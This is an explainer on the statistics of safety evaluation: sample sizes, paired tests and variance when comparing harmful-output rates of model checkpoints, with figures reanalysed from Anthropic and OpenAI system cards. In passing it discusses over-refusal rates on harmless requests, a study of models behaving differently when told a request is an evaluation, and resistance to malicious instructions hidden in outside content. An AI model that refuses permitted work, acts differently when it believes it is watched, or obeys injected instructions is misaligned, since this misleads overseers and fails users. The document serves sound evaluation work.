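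A checkpoint that answers harmfully at rate p gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p the left side is close to −np. When no harmful answers are observed, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a checkpoint gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. With 2,000 prompts, the bound falls to 0.15%.

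The position paper also recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates were plausible before the test, and update it with the data. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution after k harmful answers in n prompts is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For three harmful answers in 2,000 prompts, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.05% and 0.44%, close to the exact interval.

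To compare two checkpoints, the evaluator draws one rate at random from each checkpoint's distribution, notes which is lower, and repeats this many times. If A gives 40 harmful answers in 2,000 and B gives 30 in 2,000, B's rate is lower in about 88% of draws. That percentage estimates the probability that B is safer, which is what most readers want to know. But it depends on a prior that is implausible for these checkpoints. The prior makes a harmful-output rate of 90% as likely as one of 2%, and it treats A's and B's rates as unrelated, although neighbouring checkpoints usually behave alike. A prior that gave more weight to similar rates would move the figure towards 50%.

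A test on the counts of harmful answers alone needs no prior and no normal approximation. Suppose two checkpoints answer equal numbers of prompts and have the same true rate of harmful answers. Each harmful answer is then equally likely to come from either checkpoint. The probability that five harmful answers all come from the same checkpoint is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, and for six it is 3.1%. A split of 6 to 0 is therefore significant at the 5% level, but 5 to 0 is not. This holds whether each checkpoint answered 500 prompts or 50,000, as long as harmful answers are rare.

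| Harmful answers from the better checkpoint | Fewest from the worse one that reach the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 30 | 49 |

Checkpoint A gave 40 harmful answers and B gave 30. With B at 30, A would have needed 49 for the test to separate them. If both had the same true rate, chance would split 70 harmful answers at least this unevenly about 28% of the time, according to the count test. The normal approximation gave 23%. The count test is slightly more cautious because counts move in whole steps.

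The table also gives the minimum number of prompts needed to show that a fix has eliminated a rare failure. Suppose a checkpoint fails on 0.2% of prompts and extra training removes the failure completely. The old checkpoint must give at least six harmful answers for the difference to be significant, and it needs about 4,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of doing so. The new checkpoint also needs about 4,000 prompts, all answered harmlessly.

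### What published system cards support

Developers rarely publish the number of harmful cases and the number of trials. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both exact numbers. Readers usually get a percentage, sometimes with a ± value, and have to work out the counts from that.

The conclusion depends on whether ± means one standard error or a 95% range. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, reports that three models behaved appropriately in 94% (± 7), 76% (± 12) and 64% (± 14) of conversations about suicide and self-harm. All three are even percentages, which is what 50 conversations per model would produce. The standard errors would then be about 3, 6 and 7 points. The printed values are about twice that, so they are probably 95% ranges. If so, a gap between two models is significant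 at the 5% level when it exceeds the square root of the sum of their squared ± values.

The table below covers five pairs of models from two Anthropic cards. The last column gives the result of the sample-size formula, treating the printed rates as the true ones.

| Models and test | Harmless rates | Gap | Combined ± | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, standard requests | 99.27% and 97.84% | 1.43 | 0.14 | 1,100 |
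| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, harder requests | 99.19% and 99.14% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 520,000 |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 96.34% and 94.67% | 1.67 | 0.75 | 2,400 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, no system prompt | 97.09% and 96.94% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 200,000 |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.54% and 99.53% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 7.3 million |

The first gap, 1.43 points, is ten times its combined ± value, so sampling error can't explain it. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on those prompts. But Anthropic attributes the difference almost entirely to one newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. On the harder requests, which did not include that category, the two models are only 0.05 points apart. The 1.43-point gap therefore does not show a general decline in safety, however small its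 sampling error.

Subtracting overall rates also hides how the gap between models changes with the reasoning mode. Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 98.33% of the standard requests when it answered directly and 97.35% when it reasoned at length first. Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% in both modes, so the gap was 0.94 percentage points for direct answers and 1.92 with lengthy reasoning. OpenAI runs such tests in a single mode. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 models, it measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings in use, to reflect the vast majority of usage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates would not be comparable even if the prompts were the same.

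On the harder requests, the 0.05-point gap is about a third of its combined ± value. If the gap were real, confirming it would take roughly 520,000 prompts per model, but Anthropic used 1,000 per category. The card describes the two models as similar on this test, and the figures don't support a stronger claim.

The gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is clear, but nearly all of its uncertainty comes from Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives ± 0.16 for Opus 5 and ± 0.73 for Fable 5.1. If answers were independent, those values would correspond to about 53,000 answers from Opus 5 and only 3,600 from Fable 5.1. Further tests of Opus 5 would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty. When two models have similar rates, dividing a fixed number of prompts about equally between them gives the smallest error in the gap.

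Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 is close to a control experiment. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. The harmful-request tests exclude production safeguards, so unless the runs differed in some other way, Anthropic measured one model twice. The two rates differed by 0.15 points, which is within the combined ± value, as expected, but fifteen times the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai.

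In that last pair, the harmful-output rates are 0.46% for Fable 5 and 0.47% for Fable 5.1. The combined ± value of 0.11 points is large relative to those rates, so the newer model's rate could be about a fifth lower than the older one's or a quarter higher. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the two are equally safe unless the evaluator has set a margin in advance. A bigger test would not be a sensible remedy, because it would need 7.3 million prompts per model, far more than the roughly 30,000 answers that the ± values imply.

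The normal approximation fails for some entries. On requests related to child sexual abuse and exploitation, Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a harmless rate of 99.95% (± 0.07), a range that extends past 100%. Two harmful answers in 4,000 would produce those figures. For that count, the exact interval for the harmless rate runs from 99.82% to 99.99%, so the harmful-output rate could plausibly be as high as 0.18%, rather than the 0.12% that the printed range suggests. Opus 4.6 scored 99.86% (± 0.12) on the same test, which fits about five harmful answers in a similar number. The difference between five and two is far from significant, and Anthropic rightly treats the models as level.

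A refusal rate of zero is even harder to interpret. In a companion test without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of the harmless requests, and Anthropic gives no error figure for that result. Opus 5 refused 0.09% (± 0.02) and Fable 5 0.01% (± 0.01). By the rule of three, no refusals in 30,000 answers would put Fable 5.1's rate below 0.01%, clearly below Opus 5's. No refusals in 3,600 answers would only put it below 0.08%, which makes even the comparison with Opus 5 close. Neither sample size would separate Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.

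Comparisons also have to stay within one card. Anthropic notes in both cards that results for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. Subtracting a rate in one card from a rate in another therefore mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the evaluations.

OpenAI's figures cover a similar range. About 240 prompts per model would give 80% power to detect GPT-6 Astra's rise from 96.23% to 99.79% on malicious instructions hidden in outside content. On StrongReject, o3 and o4-mini have reported scores of 0.97 and 0.96. If these were the exact rates, detecting the difference with the same power would take about 5,300 prompts per model. The public StrongReject suite has 313 prompts, and using each one once would give about 10% power.

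OpenAI's main safety benchmark now consists of difficult prompts. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated", so it built new ones from cases where its existing models still fell short. When failure rates are higher, a given proportional improvement takes fewer prompts to detect. However, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, and this claim therefore applies to hard cases, not ordinary use.

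## What shared prompts gain, and when they gain nothing

A and B answered the same 2,000 prompts, whereas the estimate of 10,800 prompts per checkpoint assumes they answer different ones. The evaluator can therefore count the prompts that both failed. If nearly all of B's failures are also A's, then A's 40 failures and B's 30 are strong evidence that B is safer. If the failures hardly overlap, sharing the prompts adds no precision.

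### The gap depends only on discordant prompts

Every prompt belongs in one cell of a two-by-two table:

| | B harmful | B harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | a | b | 40 |
| A harmless | c | d | 1,960 |
| Total | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 |

A's harmful-output rate is (a + b)/n and B's is (a + c)/n, so the measured gap is

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n.

Prompts on which both checkpoints fail cancel out of the difference in failures, and prompts on which neither fails add nothing to it. The difference therefore depends only on the b + c discordant prompts, on which exactly one checkpoint fails. The totals fix b − c at 10, but b + c can range from 10 to 70.

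To find the standard error, score each prompt +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, δ. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1, so the average squared score is the discordant share, ψ, which is the proportion of prompts that are discordant. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

standard error of the gap = √((ψ − δ²)/n).

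Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the prompt-by-prompt differences whenever two models answer the same questions. If A and B share 25 failures, 20 of the 2,000 prompts are discordant, so ψ is 1% and the standard error is 0.22 points, about half the 0.415 points for separate prompts.

### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician McNemar turned this observation into a significance test. If A and B have the same underlying rate, the two kinds of discordant prompt are equally likely. Each discordant prompt is then like the toss of a fair coin, and b follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses. When b is larger than c, the exact two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction, is

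p = 2 × [C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m)]/2ᵐ,

where m = b + c and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of m. If all 30 of B's failures are also A's, the ten discordant prompts all count against A, and p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002.

| Failures in common | A alone fails | B alone fails | Standard error of the gap | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.16 points | 0.002 |
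| 25 | 15 | 5 | 0.22 points | 0.04 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.27 points | 0.10 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 0.42 points | 0.28 |

The measured gap is 0.5 points in every row. When A and B have no failures in common, all 70 harmful answers are discordant, and McNemar's test becomes the count test for separate prompts, with the same p-value of 0.28. Unrelated failures would give about this result, since the expected number in common would be 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.015 = 0.6.

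The p-value depends on b and c but not on the number of prompts. A split of 15 to 5 gives the same p-value with 2,000 prompts, where the gap is 0.5 percentage points, as with 200,000, where it is 0.005.

McNemar's original test used the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) and a large-sample approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and concluded that the exact one is too conservative. They favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For A and B with 20 failures in common, this lowers the p-value from 0.10 to 0.07, which is still not significant. When failures are very few, the choice of version can change the conclusion, as with a split of 5 to 0, which is significant at the 5% level with the mid-p version but not with the exact one. An evaluator who picks the version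 after seeing the counts can therefore decide whether a borderline result is significant.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided exact test to find out whether methods for running a model more efficiently had made it worse. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. In one variant, the model stored its intermediate calculations for earlier text with only 8 bits per number, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points from about 42%. If the two runs had been independent, the standard error of the gap would have been 0.44 points, making the gap only 1.8 standard errors. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the gap was more than four standard errors. The two versions disagreed on about 9% of questions, or roughly 2,280. The published figures imply that the original was right on about 1,240 of these and the 8-bit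 version on about 1,040.

Another 8-bit variant disagreed with the original on almost as many questions, about 2,200, but about as many answers became right as became wrong, so accuracy did not fall. Kübler and colleagues therefore reject an earlier proposal to treat disagreement on 5% or more of answers as a sign of damage. Disagreement shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but the change is for the worse only if more answers became wrong than became right.

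Kübler and colleagues also report a 0.29-point drop as significant for a larger Llama model, but that result is less secure. With all the questions pooled, its one-sided p-value is 0.025. A two-sided test, which suits checkpoints better because they can improve or get worse, would double it to just over 0.05.

Ignoring the pairing usually makes the standard error too large, which leads to fewer claims of improvement but also makes regressions harder to detect. That isn't cautious for a developer checking a new checkpoint for regressions, who should worry more about missing one than about wrongly claiming an improvement.

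### The number of shared prompts needed

For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gap must be 2.802 standard errors, as with separate prompts. Putting in the paired standard error and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²)/δ² ≈ 7.85 × ψ/δ².

The approximation works because δ² is tiny next to ψ. For a gap of 0.5 points, the formula gives:

- about 1,570 prompts if the discordant share is 0.5%
- about 4,700 if it is 1.5%
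- about 10,800 if it is 3.44%, the share when failures are independent.

Both checkpoints answer every prompt, so there are twice as many answers as prompts. Knowing only the two rates does not narrow this sevenfold range. As Kübler and colleagues point out, no single number of questions is therefore enough in general to detect an accuracy drop of a given size.

The figure of 1,570 is a minimum because b − c cannot exceed b + c, so the discordant share cannot be smaller than the gap. The two are equal only if B never fails where A succeeds. In that case ψ = δ and the formula becomes n = 7.85/δ, so the evaluator should expect about eight discordant prompts, all against A. The exact test can reach significance only with at least six, and 1,570 prompts produce six or more about 80% of the time.

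In this best case, halving the gap doubles the number of prompts needed, instead of quadrupling it as it normally would. Telling a 2.0% failure rate from a 1.75% one would take about 3,100 shared prompts, instead of 46,000 separate ones per checkpoint. Extra training that blocks one narrow kind of request might come close to this best case, if it removes failures and adds none. General training is more likely to create some new failures, and each one raises the discordant share.

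Medical researchers face the same problem when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* puts the discordant share between the gap in the two rates and the share expected if the results were independent. For A and B, that range is 0.5% to 3.44%. The share can be slightly higher if the checkpoints tend to fail on different prompts, but it cannot exceed the sum of their failure rates, 2.0% + 1.5% = 3.5%. When harm is rare, sharing prompts can cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of about seven, and in the worst case it raises that number by about 2%.

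The same paper uses a more complex formula from Miettinen. At a discordant share of 1.5%, it gives about 4,600 prompts, close to the simpler result. At the floor it gives only about 1,130, which is too few for the exact test. The test needs at least six discordant prompts, and 1,130 prompts would produce that many only about half the time.

### When the prompt decides and when chance decides

Whether shared prompts help depends on why the checkpoints fail. Suppose first that the prompt alone determines whether each checkpoint fails. 2% of prompts always draw a harmful answer from A, three quarters of those also always draw one from B, and neither checkpoint fails on any other prompt. In a set of 2,000 prompts, A fails on the same 40 every time and B fails on 30 of those. The discordant share is 0.5%, and sharing prompts removes most of the error in the estimated difference.

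Now suppose that every prompt has the same 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer from A and, independently, the same 1.5% chance of drawing one from B. A failure by A then doesn't help predict whether B will fail on the same prompt. The discordant share is 3.44%, and shared prompts give the same standard error as separate ones. The evaluator still has less work to do, writing 10,800 prompts rather than 21,600.

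Both cases give the same expected counts of 40 and 30, and the same standard error for each rate. The standard error of the gap differs because sharing prompts cancels only prompt noise, and only if the two checkpoints' average scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. If outcomes depend only on chance, each checkpoint's average score is the same on every prompt, so there is no prompt noise to cancel.

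Miller illustrates the gain with two models whose scores have no answer noise, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that pairing reduces the variance of the score difference by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but under these assumptions it should fall by half, to 1/12. Using the 1/9 figure, Miller estimates that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap. The corrected number is about 730, so pairing helps more than the example suggests.

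Real checkpoints probably fall between the two extremes. The table below adds two cases. In the mixed case, 4% of prompts are risky and the rest are safe, and on a risky prompt A fails in half its attempts and B in three eighths. In the other case, each checkpoint always fails on its own set of prompts.

| Cause of failures | Expected failures in common, out of 2,000 prompts | Discordant share | Prompts for 80% power |
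|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt decides, and B fails only where A does | 30 | 0.5% | 1,570 |
| Both fail some of the time on the same risky prompts | 15 | 2.0% | 6,300 |
| Chance decides | 0.6 | 3.44% | 10,800 |
| The prompt decides, but A and B fail on different prompts | 0 | 3.5% | 11,000 |

In the mixed case, the checkpoints have exactly the same weak spots, yet sharing prompts saves only about 40%. The remaining error is mostly answer noise, which the evaluator can reduce by collecting several answers to each prompt. Collecting more answers would not help in the last case, which has no answer noise. There, the new checkpoint has fixed 40 old failures and introduced 30 others, and the evaluator needs more prompts to tell whether it will do better on prompts of this kind.

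Running A twice on the same prompts shows how much chance affects the results. If the prompt alone determines the result, the two runs will agree on every prompt. If the result is entirely due to chance, they will disagree on about 78 of the 2,000 prompts, which is more than A and B disagree on.

A small experiment gives some idea of how harmful answers are spread over prompts. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) gave 20 requests, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and collected 42 answers to each. Of the 48 harmful answers, 29 were to a single request. The model answered that request harmfully 69% of the time, and the other 19 about 2% of the time on average. This pattern looks most like the mixed case, although 20 requests are too few to be sure.

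Wang's data on ability tests also suggest that models share weak spots, since models with similar overall accuracy tend to get the same questions right. Wang's results imply a correlation of about one half, which for A and B would mean about 18 shared failures. The discordant share would then be 1.74%, and measuring the gap would take about 5,500 prompts. But that correlation may not hold for harmful answers, so it needs to be checked before it is used for them.

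### Estimating the discordant share in a pilot

Evaluators usually check this with a pilot run. Both checkpoints answer a modest number of prompts, and the evaluator puts the share of discordant prompts into the formula.

Burnat and Davidson planned a larger study this way. They wanted to know whether a model behaves differently when told that a request is part of a safety evaluation, that it comes from a live user, or neither. Each pair compares two framings of a request to the same model, rather than the same request to two checkpoints, but the calculation is the same.

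| Comparison | Discordant share | Measured gap | Trials for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, evaluation and neutral | 18.2% | 11.8 points | 103 |
| Refusals, live user and neutral | 19.6% | 7.5 points | 274 |
| Refusals, evaluation and live user | 20.7% | 4.3 points | 884 |
| Harmful answers, evaluation and live user | 7.1% | 3.6 points | 439 |

The last column equals 7.85 × ψ/δ², apart from rounding. In the comparison between evaluation and live user, the gap is smaller for harmful answers than for refusals, but detecting it takes half as many trials because far fewer pairs are discordant.

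One weakness of the forecast, which checkpoint evaluators can avoid, is that it takes both the gap and the discordant share from the pilot. A pilot is too small to measure the gap well, or the main study would be unnecessary. If chance makes the gap look large in the pilot, the main study will be too small. It is safer to take only the discordant share from the pilot and set δ to the smallest gap that would affect the decision.

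The other weakness is that the forecast is based on the number of trials, while the planned study's sample size is the number of requests. The pilot had 280 pairs of answers for each comparison, but they came from only 20 requests with 14 pairs each, and answers to the same request tend to be similar. For harmful answers, 14 of the 20 requests showed no difference between the two framings, so the whole gap came from the other six, and the figure of 439 is a rough guide at best.

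When harm is rare, the pilot also needs to be fairly large. If the true discordant share for A and B is 1.5%, a pilot of 200 prompts will yield about three discordant ones. The exact 95% interval for the share is then 0.3% to 4.3%, which includes every possible value, so the pilot doesn't narrow the range. A pilot of 2,000 prompts will yield about 30 discordant ones and an interval of 1.0% to 2.1%. The estimated number of prompts needed is then between about 3,200 and 6,700.

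The evaluator can keep the pilot answers and add to them, as long as the decision to add more depends only on the total number of discordant prompts and not on how they split between the checkpoints. If the checkpoints have equal rates, each discordant prompt is like a fair coin toss however many there are, so looking at the total does not raise the rate of false alarms. That rate does rise if the evaluator looks at the split and keeps adding prompts until it becomes significant.

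### Shared prompts with more than two models

McNemar's test compares two models on one yes-or-no label per prompt. With more models, or with several people rating each answer, evaluators can use a mixed model. This regression estimates an effect for each AI model and an adjustment for each prompt and each rater. The prompt adjustment serves the same purpose as pairing, because it accounts for prompts that draw worse answers from every model.

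In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) applied this method to eight models that accept both text and images. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus in the first phase and a successor to each in the second. All eight models answered the same 726 prompts, which 26 professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. People rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), for a total of 82,256 ratings.

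Prompts differed far more than raters. The prompt adjustments had a standard deviation of 1.52 on the regression's log-odds scale, compared with 0.60 for raters. A prompt one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of a higher harm rating by about 4.6. Giving each model its own set of prompts would therefore have added a lot of noise.

Shared prompts could not remove the error from changing the rater panel between phases. The standard errors were about 0.06 for comparisons between GPT-4o and other first-phase models, but about 0.24 for comparisons between GPT-4o and second-phase models, although the prompts were identical. The change of raters explains nearly all of the increase. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve the second. If the two panels had no members in common, the difference between their average strictness would have a standard error of 0.60 × √(1/17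 + 1/12) = 0.23. The study's purpose was to compare an older model with its successor, and this was the less precise comparison. Having the same people rate both generations would have fixed this.

Even the 0.06 is probably too small. Each model answered each prompt once, and 12 to 16 people on average rated that answer. The regression has no adjustment for the individual answer, so it treats all those ratings as separate evidence about the model. But if an answer was unusually bad by chance, every rater saw that same answer. Adding raters reduces the noise in the ratings but not the chance variation in the model's answers.

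The study's exact numbers should also be treated with caution. Ford and colleagues report that the fitting procedure did not fully converge, and their attack success rates are inconsistent. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, the rate is 4.3% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. The study illustrates the method well, but it is a poor source of estimates of small differences between releases.

### Sharing the random numbers as well

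Answer noise does not cancel between A and B because each checkpoint uses its own random numbers to generate answers. An evaluator who controls the software can give both the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows when this helps.

A common way to sample a token (a word or part of a word) is to add a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. If A and B use the same random numbers and assign similar probabilities, they will usually pick the same token.

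The method leaves each checkpoint's harmful-output rate unchanged, because each still draws from its own probabilities in the normal way. Only the relation between the two sets of answers changes. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that

variance with separate random numbers = variance with shared ones + 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is that of the two scores under shared random numbers. Sharing therefore helps if the models tend to succeed and fail together when they have the same luck. The paper proves that this happens when there are only two possible one-token answers. It also proves it for one-token answers from a larger vocabulary, provided the two models are similar enough.

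The case with two possible answers shows how large the gain could be. Suppose each checkpoint replies with a single word, either complying or refusing, and chance alone decides which. With separate random numbers, A and B both comply on only 0.03% of prompts. With shared random numbers, A complies every time B does, so both comply on 1.5%. The discordant share falls from 3.44% to 0.5%, and the number of prompts needed falls from 10,800 to 1,570. In a case this simple, the evaluator could also read the two probabilities directly instead of sampling, as the paper notes.

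Harmful answers are usually hundreds of tokens long. Once A and B sample different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and using the same random numbers no longer keeps their outputs similar. The gain should therefore be smaller, but how much smaller has to be measured.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on ability benchmarks. On multiple-choice computer science questions, comparing two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for an equally accurate estimate. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as an original and a compressed copy, and was close to zero for models that differed a lot. Among pairs of Qwen models, about 40% had a reduction of at least 10% on those computer science questions, compared with 61% on mathematics problems with one-number answers and 32% on programming tasks. The programming tasks, where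 the fewest pairs gained, also had the longest answers. This fits the idea that the two models' texts diverge as they get longer, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

None of these tests measured harmful answers, so the savings may not carry over to them. Neighbouring checkpoints are still a promising case because they are very similar and normally have the same vocabulary, which the method requires. The paper also suggests using the method to compare versions during development. The method takes no extra computing time. The main obstacle is access, because someone who can only send prompts to a finished product usually cannot set the random numbers.

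When a judge compares two answers and picks the better one, sharing random numbers can change the expected share of wins, and with it the ranking. In one experiment, Llama 8B and its 8-bit copy tied for first place with separate random numbers, but the original ranked higher with shared ones. Sharing random numbers does not change the expected difference between two harmful-output rates.

Some answer noise remains even when the software makes no random choices. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, always picking the most probable token. The score changed on 1.3% of questions, and on up to 2.8% when they used different hardware or software. Computers round each step of a long calculation, so when the order of the steps varies between runs, the result can vary too, sometimes enough to change a token and everything after it.

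## Repeated answers and related prompts

An evaluator who can't control the random numbers can still reduce answer noise by drawing several answers to each prompt and averaging them. The benefit depends on how much of the gap's error comes from the answers rather than the prompts. The prompts may also be related, in which case they add less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

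### Splitting the variance of a gap

Suppose checkpoints A and B both answer the same n prompts K times each. For a given prompt, let a be the probability that A answers harmfully and b the probability that B does. The prompt's score is the share of A's answers that are harmful minus the share of B's that are. The measured gap is the average score over all prompts.

Part of the variation in these scores is prompt noise, because a − b differs from prompt to prompt. Let ω² be the variance of a − b across prompts. The rest is answer noise. A single answer from A has variance a(1 − a), so the average of K independent answers has variance a(1 − a)/K, and the same goes for B. Let σ² be the average of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) over all prompts. Then

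variance of the gap = (ω² + σ²/K)/n.

Repeated answers shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of prompts is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²/K)/δ²,

which is Miller's planning formula with the same K for both checkpoints. At K = 1 it agrees with the formula based on discordant prompts.

Take a case in which a tenth of the prompts are risky. On these, A answers harmfully 20% of the time and B 15% of the time, and neither ever fails on the rest. The overall rates are again 2.0% and 1.5%. The difference a − b is 0.05 on a tenth of the prompts and zero elsewhere, so

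- ω² = 0.1 × 0.05² − 0.005² = 0.000225
- σ² = 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.02875.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| 5 | 1,880 | 9,400 |
| 10 | 970 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 160 | 16,000 |
| Unlimited | 71 | Unlimited |

Collecting ten answers per prompt cuts the number of prompts needed by almost 90% but slightly increases the total number of answers, so it saves the work of writing prompts but not computing time. If A and B behaved like this, five answers to each of the existing 2,000 prompts would be enough for 80% power.

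### When new prompts are the better purchase

Repetition works so well in this case because B is a little safer than A on every risky prompt, which makes the prompt noise tiny. Suppose instead that B's training fixed some weaknesses and worsened others, so that B fails 5% of the time on half of the risky prompts and 25% of the time on the other half. B's overall rate is still 1.5%, and with one answer per prompt the evaluator still needs 9,100 prompts. But ω² is more than five times as large. With ten answers per prompt, the evaluator now needs about 1,260 prompts, or 12,600 answers from each checkpoint. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the evaluator needs 385 prompts.

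For a fixed number of answers, one per prompt is always the most precise choice. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the exchange rate for a single model's score, in which k answers to one prompt are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. The paper's training method draws a fresh prompt for every answer, since it has thousands of them available.

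When B is slightly safer on every risky prompt, ρ is 0.18 for A's own rate, so ten answers to the same prompt are worth only 3.8 independent ones. For the gap between A and B, ρ is replaced by prompt noise's share of the total variance, which is 0.008, so ten answers from each checkpoint are worth 9.3. Subtracting one checkpoint's rate from the other's removes most of the prompt noise and leaves mainly noise that repeated answers can reduce.

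Prompts are rarely free, especially if experts have to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats for a single model when a new prompt has a price. Applied to a gap, their result is

best K = √[(σ² × cost of a prompt)/(ω² × cost of one more answer from each checkpoint)].

If a prompt costs as much as one answer from each checkpoint, the best K is about 11 when B is slightly safer on every risky prompt, and about 5 when B is safer on some and less safe on others. K needn't be exact, since in the first case five answers per prompt would cost only about 5% more than eleven for the same precision.

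When prompts are very expensive, the formula gives a few prompts with many answers each, which makes the normal approximation unreliable. The comparison in the last row of the table would depend on only about seven risky prompts out of 71. Suppose an evaluator collects 2,000 answers per checkpoint, 100 on each of 20 prompts. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the prompts is risky, in which case both measured rates and the estimated standard error would be zero even though the checkpoints differ.

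In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 independent questions. Repeated answers don't help, because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of prompts and, when harm is rare, on how many of them are risky.

Miller advises against reducing answer noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn answer noise into prompt noise, which repetition can't reduce. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question is always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The result could be worse for rare harms.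 A checkpoint that refuses a risky request 80% of the time would probably always refuse it at temperature zero. A and B could then both score zero, and the test would miss the difference that matters to users.

### How much of the noise comes from answers

Wang's study of ability tests compares every pair of models that answered the same test. Where the models answered each question several times, Wang split the variance of their score differences into prompt noise and answer noise. Answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, each model gave about 1,000 answers per problem. The standard error from answer noise there was about twice that from prompt noise, so answer noise contributed about four fifths of the variance.

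Wang illustrates the possible gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
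| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging each reduce the error by about a third, and together they reduce it by two thirds or more.

In another example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Wang then averaged each problem's score over five neighbouring checkpoints in each run, and the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. The standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from random variation in the answers. With that ratio, the variance formula predicts a rise to 3.6, close to the observed 3.5.

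Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints measures a stretch of each training run rather than one checkpoint, which is reasonable for comparing two training recipes. A developer who has to choose one checkpoint to release should draw five answers from each candidate instead.

A steady lead over many checkpoints can also be misleading, because you can't detect prompt noise by retesting on the same questions. In Wang's example, two models' training data include random subsets of the test questions, and one subset is slightly larger. The model trained on the larger subset stays ahead at every later checkpoint, although it is no better on other questions.

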